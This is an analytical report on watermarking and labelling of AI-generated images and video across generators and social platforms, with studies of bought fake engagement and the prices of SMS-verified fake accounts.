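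In practice, whoever runs the final product decides whether its images carry a mark. The Australian company Leonardo.Ai added no mark to pictures that its model made on its own site, but Canva added metadata to pictures that its Dream Lab made with a Leonardo.Ai model. The French company Mistral attached Content Credentials to pictures that its chatbot made with a Black Forest Labs model. In such cases, the mark either differed from the one the model's developer used or did not show that another company's model was involved.

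Rijsbosch and colleagues propose building the mark into the model, so that companies using it would have to remove the mark deliberately instead of remembering to add it. Researchers, including some at Meta, have worked on methods that do this. Because many products use models from a few developers, persuading a handful of companies could change the output of hundreds of apps. Those companies resemble the small group of adopters that Heal and Kunreuther thought could lead the rest to adopt. However, people have already downloaded unmarked models, and developers cannot recall those copies.

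The gap is easier to close when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced SynthID watermarks for images from its programming interface (API) as well as from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Apps that use the API now receive images that already carry the watermark. An app may still drop the Content Credentials, but it would have to alter the image itself to remove the watermark.

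### Large generators in 2026

OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on July 31, 2026, and in October announced that it would extend this work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. It had been late to adopt invisible watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as companies known to have deployed them by September 2025. That list omits the open-source watermark that Rijsbosch and colleagues detected, but it is a fair guide to the largest companies.

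The best later measurement is by some of the same researchers. On September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asked ten widely used tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file with a metadata reader, C2PA's verification tool, OpenAI's checker for images and a SynthID check through Gemini. Fifteen files carried a machine-readable mark. The other two, an image and a video from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

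It would be wrong to conclude that marking rose from 38 percent to 88 percent. The later sample contains only large tools, so the fair comparison is with the 8 out of 10 companies that ran their own models in 2025. Five tools appear in both studies, and all five marked their images both times. What changed was the kind of mark:

| Tool | Marks on images in 2025 | Marks on images in September 2026 |
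|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Google's Gemini | Other metadata and a watermark | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | Content Credentials |
| Runway | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| xAI's Grok | Other metadata | Content Credentials |

The tests found SynthID in only four of the 17 files: Gemini's image and video, and one image each from OpenAI and Runway. In the other 11 marked files, metadata was the only machine-readable mark that the four tools could find. Some of those files may also have carried a watermark that the researchers could not read, since Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, use their own. The video the researchers made in OpenAI's developer tools had neither SynthID nor a visible logo. It did carry Content Credentials, which the developer version of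 Sora had lacked when The Washington Post tested it in 2025.

Among the large tools in these tests, Luma is the clearest case of a generator with no machine-readable mark. In 2025, two of the companies with their own models, Leonardo.Ai and Craiyon, added no machine-readable mark, though Craiyon put a visible mark on its pictures. The evidence on smaller apps and downloadable models is older. The September 2026 test did not include models that people run on their own computers, so the five unmarked models on Hugging Face remain the best measurement of that group.

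The share of generators that mark their output can also differ greatly from the share of AI images that carry a mark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's own total as more than 100 billion marked images and videos by May 2026, and *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts it above 180 billion by October. Nobody has a reliable count of all AI images, so these totals cannot be turned into a percentage. But if a few large companies make most of the world's AI pictures, most of those pictures could carry a mark even though most generators add none. That would help when an ordinary user posts a convincing picture without mentioning AI, but much less against a deceiver, who needs only one good generator that adds no mark.

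Public commitments are a poor guide to how widely AI generators mark their output. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, but many of them do not make generators. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content by August 2026, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

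### Who can check for a mark

A mark is of little use to people who can't read it. Anyone can read Content Credentials that are still attached to a file, but each watermark needs its own detector, and until recently almost every public detector covered only one company.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) compared the main detectors in September 2026. Meta's detector looks for Content Seal, the company's own watermark. TikTok's covers the output of ByteDance tools such as CapCut. OpenAI's checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs but not video, so journalists have tried uploading screenshots from suspicious clips. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, may have the most restrictive arrangement. It uses SynthID, but according to its help page, its detector reads only its own marks and not those that Google, Nvidia or OpenAI add with the same technology.

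In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies whose tools had enough users to fall under a new California law on AI transparency. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them appeared to have no public detector of their own. The two organisations ran 243 tests, and only one of the six available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

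People often crop pictures before posting them, and cropping is one reason a detector can miss its own company's images. Reuters tested Meta's detector in July 2026, the week Meta released it, on 40 images from Meta's new generator, Muse Image. Hiru News' *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026) reported that the detector recognised all 40 originals but failed on 55 percent of them after cropping. The crops left roughly a third to a half of each picture, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could lose the signal.

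Google's SynthID Detector, the nearest thing to a shared watermark detector, opened to the public in early October 2026. It had been limited to selected testers for more than a year, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Anyone who signs in can now check images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Support for Apple is due soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. For video and audio, the detector also shows which segments carry the mark.

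One detector shared by four companies is an improvement on four separate websites. However, the portal's front page describes it as "not a general AI detector", and Google's terms bar software from checking files in bulk. A fact-checker can use it on one suspicious photograph, but a small platform could not run every upload through it. OpenAI offers automated access to its own checker, so outside services can build it into their systems, but it only covers OpenAI's output.

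Watermarks are harder to check for in text than in images. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models in August 2026. Nemecek and colleagues found no public tool that could test either company's system, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID for text on two freely downloadable models. Detection was little better than chance on computer code.

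Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector looks for statistical traces that AI video often contains, so it needs no watermark and works across generators. Nvidia intends it for newsrooms and content moderators, but anyone can try a demonstration version, which gave EBU mixed results. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and even a correct result would not establish which company's tool made the file.

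### What a "no mark found" result means

Detecting a mark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the version of SynthID that it offers to partners recognised 99.72 percent of marked images after a wide range of alterations, at a threshold where one unmarked image in 1,000 was wrongly flagged. Failing to detect a mark is much weaker evidence that an image is not AI-generated, because the image may have lost its mark, come from a generator that adds none, or been made before its generator began marking images.

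The person checking may also have used the wrong detector. For example, the image that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with Meta AI in September 2026 carried Meta's AI label in a metadata field that follows a standard from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry. The general metadata reader found the label in the untouched file, but the three best-known checkers (C2PA's verification tool, OpenAI's checker and the SynthID check) found no sign of AI.

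*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's checker on 200 images from X that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and on 200 real photographs. The checker found SynthID in 36 of the AI images, or 18 percent, and in none of the photographs. It found no Content Credentials on any of them, because X removes metadata on upload. The first image with SynthID had appeared on X on April 25, 2026, so many of the others were probably made before OpenAI had finished introducing the watermark. OpenAI's newer images should carry it more often, but older ones will stay in circulation without it.

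If a fact-checker ran the detector on all 400 pictures, half of them AI-made, it would identify 36 as AI-made. Of the remaining 364, 164 would also be AI-made, so a picture with no detected mark would have a 45 percent chance of being AI-made, compared with 50 percent before the check. If the detector had found marks in 95 percent of the AI images, that chance would have fallen to about 5 percent.

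Even then, the reassurance would hold only for pictures like the ones in the test. The rate might be 95 percent among everyday AI images but close to zero among images from people who chose a generator because it doesn't add marks. If so, a negative result on one of their pictures would not change the fact-checker's estimate. The people whose pictures most need checking are also the most likely to choose such a generator.

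*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) sets out what it would take for a missing record to count as evidence. Real photographs would need signed records too, so that a file without one would stand out. Camera makers, editing programs, hosts and AI companies would all have to take part, and hosts would have to preserve the records. The approach also assumes that nobody in the chain is trying to defeat the system. Until these conditions are met, most genuine pictures online will have no record either, so an AI image stripped of its record won't stand out.

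## Upload tests of whether platforms keep and show the marks

In September 2026, 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with large AI tools carried a machine-readable mark. Outsiders cannot inspect the platform software that determines whether viewers learn of such a mark, but they can post a file whose origin they know, see whether a label appears, and download the file to check what remains of the mark. Journalists and academics ran four such tests between October 2025 and September 2026.

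### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post tested eight platforms with just one Sora video. All eight stripped the video's Content Credentials, and only YouTube gave any notice.

A test with one video is reasonably good evidence of whether a platform strips the marks, because the platform's software probably treats similar uploads alike. It is much weaker evidence of how often the platform labels AI material, because a platform that labelled half of all such videos would still fail a single test half the time.

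The choice of a video also mattered because Meta and Pinterest had said they would use the standard to label AI images but had not promised to label video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use it to label AI video, so the result showed that they had not kept their promise. Snapchat appeared to have no ties to the standard, and X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought it.

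### Indicator's two audits

Indicator published a much larger test later the same month. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best with images, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

Most surprisingly, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content that people had made with the companies' own AI tools. Neither company needed another company's file format or detector to recognize this content, so the more likely explanation is that the teams building the generators and the teams running the platforms had not connected their systems.

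In March 2026, Indicator published a second audit, based on more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent of the files uploaded to them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently.

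### Where the labels were lost

According to the second audit, the outcome depended on how the file was made, which device uploaded it, and which platform received it.

The generator mattered because companies used different places to record that a file was AI-made. Google and OpenAI put this information in Content Credentials. Meta AI put it in an ordinary metadata field defined by IPTC and added no Content Credentials, although Meta sat on C2PA's steering committee. As a result, only platforms that checked the IPTC field could use the mark on Meta's images.

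IPTC worked out from the results where each platform looked for marks. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the IPTC field, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex Content Credentials that Google used, so it labelled material from OpenAI and Meta and missed Google's. If each company supplied a third of the files, those failures alone would explain why both platforms scored 67 percent.

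Although the two platforms had equal scores, LinkedIn labelled a Google image but not a Meta one, and Pinterest did the reverse. IPTC recommends that every generator write the statement in both places, which would take little effort and would not require any platform to change its software. Pinterest, which already read the IPTC field, could then have labelled Google's files, and LinkedIn could have labelled Meta's.

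A file can lose its metadata before it reaches the platform, so the device used matters. Mantzarlis lost a video's metadata by saving the video to a laptop, then found that cropping had the same effect. An upload test that always starts with the original download will therefore overstate how many marks survive ordinary use.

Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An upload test can therefore detect a missing label, but it can't determine whether the platform read the data without showing a label or never checked for it.

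### What the companies said

Google told the Post that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond. When Indicator asked about its first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok replied on background, did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

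None of the published replies named a specific technical obstacle. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, had asked for those details so that others could help solve the problem. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thought the platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA at once and lacked only the will. The incompatible versions suggest that some of the difficulty was real. But a platform can find such incompatibilities by uploading a few files from each large generator, as Indicator did with far fewer staff.

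### The September 2026 test

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test on September 21, 2026. They used an empty account with standard settings to post their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube as well. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | September 2026, all files | September 2026, files with Content Credentials |
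|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |

The two tests used different files, so small changes between the columns mean little, but Instagram's improvement is too large to explain that way. It seemed to ignore Content Credentials in March but labelled every file that had them in September, including all four from Google and OpenAI. Meta had evidently changed something in between.

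The platforms also recognised output from their own companies' tools. Instagram labelled the Meta AI image, TikTok labelled both CapCut files, X labelled both Grok files, and YouTube labelled the Gemini video. In this sample of only six files, Rijsbosch and colleagues did not see the failures that Indicator had reported a year earlier.

Platforms labeled other companies' files less reliably. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee in July, when C2PA (2026) praised its "early and scaled implementation" of the standard. Two months later, TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, Runway's image or Adobe's image, although all of them carried Content Credentials. YouTube did not label videos from OpenAI and Grok that also carried Content Credentials. Every platform labeled the Gemini files. Files from the Chinese generator Kling AI, which had metadata but no readable Content Credentials, got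 one label in seven uploads.

YouTube labeled the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark. It may have used a detection system introduced in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the system labels a video when it detects significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not disclosed any. Creators can overrule it, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube also moved its labels for realistic AI material from the description to below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, its short-video format. The notice that the Post found behind a click would therefore be easier to see today.

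X had the lowest score and does not disclose how it detects AI material. The only change reported at X since the test came in November, when Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the company was testing automatic tagging of posts that AI may have generated.

Platforms' removal of marks has changed less than their labelling. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts from the platforms that allowed it, most of the original marks were gone. The marks that survived were those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still find, which fits the claim that watermarks outlast metadata. TikTok consistently attached a new record of its own label to the downloaded file, and YouTube did so in some cases. On the other platforms, someone who downloaded a labelled clip and posted it elsewhere would usually pass on neither the original record nor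 any record of the label. TikTok (2025) had acknowledged this problem when it announced an invisible watermark for content from its own tools, although only TikTok could read it at the time.

In the September test, the results for TikTok and X differed by only three files, and a single new account may not receive the same treatment as an established one. The researchers uploaded no genuine photographs or videos, so the test can't show how often platforms mislabel real material, and a platform that put an AI label on everything would have scored 100 percent.

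### Test uploads compared with real posts

These tests measure whether platforms handle an easy case properly, in which the uploader isn't trying to evade detection. In the September test, the testers posted untouched files of a person walking down a street from an account with no audience and deleted them after a day, so a missing label deceived nobody. The tests don't measure how many people a missing label misleads, which also depends on the post and on [how viewers interpret unlabelled content].

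Samples of real posts are closer than test uploads to what users see. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms, and three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts. Among those found with keywords such as "war", "migrants" and "police", they identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14, or 33 percent, carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

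About 33 percent of real posts were labeled, against 61 percent of test uploads, as one would expect if files often lose their marks before posting or come from generators that add none. Some posts also dated from before the platforms improved their checks. The 33 percent includes labels that creators added themselves, so the platforms' automatic detection caught even fewer. On Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could tell the two kinds of label apart, creators had added about 40 percent of all AI labels in the larger collection.

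Labelling was probably worse a year earlier. In October 2025, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Only 16.5 percent of the AI-generated misinformation they found had a visible label, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, had found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results in 2025. On Instagram, it found labels on 23 percent, but the sample was only 13 posts. These studies looked for different things in different places, so they can't establish a trend by themselves.

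### A rough estimate of coverage

Combining the share of generators that mark their output with the share of marked items that get a label gives a rough estimate of coverage, meaning the chance that an AI-made item ends up with a label. The 2025 study of 50 image systems found marks in 38 percent, and Indicator's first audit found labels on 33 percent of posts:

0.38 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13

On these figures, about one AI-made item in eight would get a label, but the two numbers come from different samples. The first counts image generators and gives an obscure app the same weight as ChatGPT, so it is probably too low for the typical AI image. The second counts posts, including images and videos, from a much narrower set of tools.

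Multiplying them also assumes that the 33 percent refers only to marked files. Some of Indicator's posts may have had no mark to begin with, in which case the estimate counts the generator's failure twice and comes out too low. The September 2026 test allows a cleaner calculation. Without Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 percent. The table shows how far the answer moves when either number changes:

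| Share of items with a mark | 33% of marked items get a label | 65% of marked items get a label |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (50 image systems, 2025) | 13% | 25% |
| 88% (large tools, September 2026) | 29% | 58% |

The 58 percent applies to untouched files from well-known tools in September 2026. The 13 percent is closer to what someone would have found in 2025 by picking a generator at random from that year's list. For a deceiver who chooses a generator that adds no mark, the first figure is zero, and a label can come only from a system that doesn't rely on marks, such as YouTube's.

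## Bought fake engagement and the price of fake accounts

A researcher can test a platform's AI labels by uploading one file from one account, but defences against fake accounts need a different test because most of the accounts belong to sellers who run thousands of them. Some sellers offer engagement (likes, comments, shares, views and followers), which their fake accounts deliver to any post the customer names. Others rent out phone numbers that can receive SMS verification codes. Researchers can study these markets by buying engagement and counting how much of it remains, or by recording prices and working out what they imply about the platforms' defences.

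### The StratCom purchases

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) is a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, though its reports do not represent NATO's views. Since 2019 it has run experiments in which it buys fake engagement. In the first, it spent €300 on engagement for 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The researchers identified 18,739 accounts involved in the manipulation, and four in five of the purchased items were still online after four weeks.

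Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe the sixth round in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. Between September and November 2025, they registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts from them. They then ordered engagement from ten sellers, at a stated cost of €252. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and some followers. The researchers identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this engagement. They counted the engagement still on each post after four weeks and checked after five weeks whether the fake accounts still existed.

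| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

The average removal rate was 50.4 percent, the highest in the series. This is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, so platforms did not necessarily remove half of the 30,011 accounts. The report does not give the number of accounts on each platform. If most were on TikTok, the overall share removed would be far lower.

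The platforms also differed in how they handled automated registration. The researchers built software that opened accounts automatically, using rented phone numbers and email addresses. It worked on TikTok and YouTube without a CAPTCHA. On X and Instagram it usually had to pass one, which an outside service solved. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. VKontakte, a Russian network, allows registration only through its mobile app, which the software could not operate.

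A platform's strictness at registration was therefore a poor predictor of how many fake accounts it later removed. X let automated accounts register but removed most of the fake accounts within weeks. Facebook blocked the automated accounts immediately but left 61 percent of the sellers' accounts in place, presumably because sellers have better methods than a research team uses on its first attempt.

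### Removing accounts and removing their engagement

Deleting a fake account does not always remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte removed 96 percent of the accounts, yet 70 percent of the bought engagement stayed online, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that this included engagement from deleted accounts. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement.

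TikTok did the reverse, removing only 4 percent of the accounts but either 17 or 32 percent of the engagement, depending on which of the report's two figures is right. A platform can evidently remove suspicious likes without removing the accounts that gave them.

Deleting fake accounts takes away the seller's tools and protects whoever the accounts would have targeted next, while deleting fake engagement corrects the popularity that readers see on a post. Both help less when they come late. In 2025, sellers delivered an average of about 76.5 percent of the ordered engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96 percent in 2024. The researchers treat slower delivery as a sign of better detection, because sellers may have to spread out their activity or replace what a platform blocks.

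After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. Facebook had the highest removal rate, while X removed 2.5 percent and VKontakte 2 percent. X and VKontakte had already removed the largest shares of fake accounts on their own, so the accounts left to report were ones their systems had missed. Their low response rates are therefore weak evidence that they ignore their users.

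TikTok was the only company to discuss the findings with the researchers. It said its own tracking showed improvement from year to year. After the researchers gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others. TikTok could therefore remove bought engagement when someone reported it, but its routine checks had missed these posts.

In the 2025 round, the researchers also paid €130 to run adverts from bought fake accounts and received 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. They then paid €121 for fake comments on the adverts. More than three times the number ordered appeared on Instagram, compared with about 25 percent on X, 21 percent on YouTube, less than 1 percent on Facebook and none on TikTok. But TikTok left most of the bought engagement on ordinary posts, so one company's defences can be strong in one product and weak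 in another.

### How much has changed since 2024

The 2025 report puts the average account removal rate at about 13 percent in 2024, which would mean that the rate almost quadrupled in a year. But the previous *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) gave 15 percent. Dividing the 2024 total by seven platforms instead of six gives the lower figure, but the seventh, Bluesky, was not part of that test. The 2025 report's averages for 2021 and 2022 are also lower than the researchers' earlier figures.

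On the six platforms that both rounds covered, the average share of accounts removed rose from 15 to about 50 percent. Nearly half of that rise came from VKontakte, which went from removing 2 percent of the accounts to 96 percent. YouTube rose from 2 to 55 percent and X from 50 to 82, but TikTok only from 3 to 4. The average share of engagement still online on the same platforms changed less, falling from 89 percent to 67 or 69.

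Some of the improvement may come from changes in the experiment. The researchers followed accounts for four weeks in 2024 and five in 2025, which gave platforms an extra week to find them. The 2024 round was also much smaller, with 44 posts, six sellers and a budget of €58, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suspected that platforms had overlooked it partly for that reason. If larger orders are easier to notice, platforms would have removed more in 2025 even with unchanged defences. The researchers also used more sellers in 2025, and sellers may differ in how well they disguise their accounts.

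Three other figures in the 2025 report conflict:

- **TikTok's remaining engagement.** The text gives 83.13 percent and the table 68.13 percent. The matching decimals suggest a typing error in one of them. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, which fits the higher figure, but nothing else in the report settles the matter. Both are well below the 99.85 percent of 2024.
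- **X's account removals.** The summary says that X removed about half of the fake accounts, and the results section says 82 percent. Half was the 2024 result, so the summary may have carried over an old figure.
- **The cost.** The summary gives €252 as the price of the advertising test, while the main text gives it as the price of the engagement on ordinary posts. The two parts of the advertising test add up to €251, so the experiment as a whole probably cost more than €252. Even at €500, the researchers would have paid less than two cents for each fake account they found.

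### How the Cambridge index gathers prices

StratCom's researchers buy engagement once in each round. A group at the University of Cambridge tracks the phone verifications that sellers need before they can sell it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of an SMS verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

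According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the group found 17 sellers and considered the ten with the most web traffic. For the index it chose sellers that publish price and stock in a form software can collect, and whose verifications seemed similar in quality. A script records the price of one verification and the number on offer for each platform in each country. The index weights each price by the number on offer when it calculates averages. If a seller lists 90,000 verifications at 10 cents and 10,000 at $1, the index shows 19 cents instead of the simple average of 55.

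These are advertised prices, and the index does not record sales. The stock figures also overlap, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms and may be listed for many of them at once.

Prices varied far more by country than by social network. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

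| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Across countries, a verification averaged $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. WhatsApp and Telegram cost much more, at $1.02 and $0.89.

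Nearly all large platforms ask for a phone number, so the strength of this defence varies mostly by country. Some countries make numbers expensive to get, while others leave them almost free.

### Verifications that fail

The advertised price of a verification understates the cost of an account if some verifications fail. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts with numbers from two large sellers. One seller's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and the other's more than 90 percent. If both charged the same price and gave no refunds, an account from the first seller would cost more than four times as much, because a buyer would need almost five purchases on average instead of just over one.

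Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of phone number. Companies that provide phone services to businesses sell virtual numbers cheaply and by the thousand, but these often carry data identifying the provider, and many platforms now refuse them. Numbers on physical SIM cards from ordinary networks look like any other customer's, but sellers need large banks of hardware to supply them. Some platforms also block the internet address behind a failed registration, which makes low-quality numbers more expensive to use.

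A platform can therefore refuse virtual numbers as a defence on its own, whatever the rules on SIM cards in each country. The effect would show up in the success rate before the listed price. The index tracks prices and stock every day, but the published success rates come from the group's own small test.

### Where an account appears to come from

Strict rules in one country protect its residents better on some platforms than on others. Facebook and Instagram do not show other users which country's phone number someone registered with, so an operator targeting Japanese users can verify the account with a Russian or British number. WhatsApp and Telegram tie the account to a phone number that others can see, so an operator posing as a local needs a local number.

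If p(c) is the price of a verification in country c, the cost of a fake account aimed at country j is roughly:

- On a platform that hides the number: the lowest p(c) of any country
- On a messaging app that shows it: p(j)

The average prices in the table illustrate the difference, although each average covers many platforms. Verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $800 with the cheapest of the five countries' numbers and $49,300 with Japanese numbers. Japan's strict rules add $48,500 to the cost of a campaign that has to look Japanese on a messaging app, but nothing to the cost of one on a platform that hides the number. If Japan's prices fell to British levels, the messaging campaign would cost $1,000 and the campaign on the other platform would still cost $800.

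On platforms that hide an account's phone number, countries face a weakest-link problem, since the most permissive country sets the price for every country. After a Russian law banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers from September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. In the example above, the cheapest number without Russian ones would be British, and the campaign would cost $200 more.

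Local numbers only partly protect messaging users. Some people will answer a message from a foreign number, and a criminal who expects to make hundreds of dollars from one victim can afford $4.93 for a local one. Platforms that hide phone numbers can label accounts by country instead. X recently began to do this, and the Cambridge researchers recommend it to other platforms, but they found that many sellers already offer ways around such labels.

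### Prices before elections

The Cambridge researchers also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. They compared eight groups of services: Google's services, Facebook, Instagram, X, WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn and Telegram. In the country about to vote, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reported that prices for the other six stayed stable.

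The routing explanation fits this result well. Someone who wants to influence an election through a messaging app needs phone numbers from that country in that month, which raises prices in a small local market. Phone numbers from any country work for Facebook, so the extra demand is spread over a large world market and barely affects prices. Stable Facebook prices are therefore no evidence that Facebook had fewer influence operations.

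The study did not observe who bought the phone numbers. Roozenbeek and his co-authors infer from the timing that influence operations raised demand, but political parties' marketers or ordinary fraudsters exploiting election news could also have done so. Chance is a less likely explanation because the increase appeared on the two apps where a local number matters. On the worldwide averages, a 15 percent rise on WhatsApp adds only about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

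### Do prices track enforcement?

If strong defences make fake accounts expensive, prices could be an easy, continuous way to measure how well each platform protects itself. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices as a sign of both demand and greater efforts to block fake accounts. Roozenbeek told Reuters that messaging apps may cost more because they vet accounts more strictly, and he called X "quite lax compared to others". According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a US number for WhatsApp cost about $3 and one for X cost 8 cents.

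The StratCom results allow a check because they include both the market price of a ready-made account and the share of fake accounts each platform removed. Dividing the price by the share that survived gives a rough cost for an account that lasts five weeks.

| Platform | Price of one account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Cost per surviving account, in euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
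| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | About 1,790 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |

VKontakte has the highest price and the highest removal rate, but the other six platforms show no such pattern. X removed 82 percent of the accounts but has the second-lowest price. TikTok removed almost none, yet its accounts cost more than five times as much as X's. The rank correlation between price and removal rate, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when they are in opposite orders, is 0.38 for all seven platforms and zero without VKontakte.

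SMS verification prices don't track removal rates either. In the Cambridge averages, verifications for Meta, X, Instagram and TikTok cost between 8 and 11 cents, while removal rates on Facebook, X, Instagram and TikTok ranged from 4 to 82 percent. TikTok had the most expensive verifications of the four and the lowest removal rate.

Seven platforms are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between account prices and later removal. The ready-made accounts that sellers offer may also differ from those that delivered the engagement. But there is good reason to expect a weak link, because the price of an account covers the seller's costs up to the moment of sale and so should reflect how hard it is to register one. Later removal affects the price only if buyers care about it and can tell durable accounts from others. Someone who needs 100 likes today doesn't care whether the accounts still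 exist next month. X can be lax at registration, as Roozenbeek says, and still remove most fake accounts later.

As the last column shows, X's removals multiply the cost of a lasting account by more than five, but the starting cost is so low that the result is only 7 cents, about the same as on TikTok. A platform that made registration harder and also removed accounts quickly would gain more than from removal alone, because the two effects multiply.

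The price of fake engagement tracks enforcement somewhat more closely than the price of fake accounts does. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues priced a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. The basket cost the most on X, which removed the largest share of bought engagement, and the least on Bluesky, which removed none. This makes sense because sellers need working accounts for their next order, so they must pay to replace deleted ones. But the same sellers offered 156,000 views on X for €10, so some kinds of manipulation can be cheap even where the basket is expensive.

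### What demand does to a price

The price of a fake account can rise because a platform has made accounts harder to create or because more people want them. The increases before elections are an example of higher demand, since nothing suggests that WhatsApp and Telegram tightened their checks before each of 61 elections. An analyst who used price to measure enforcement would have concluded that both apps improved just before people voted.

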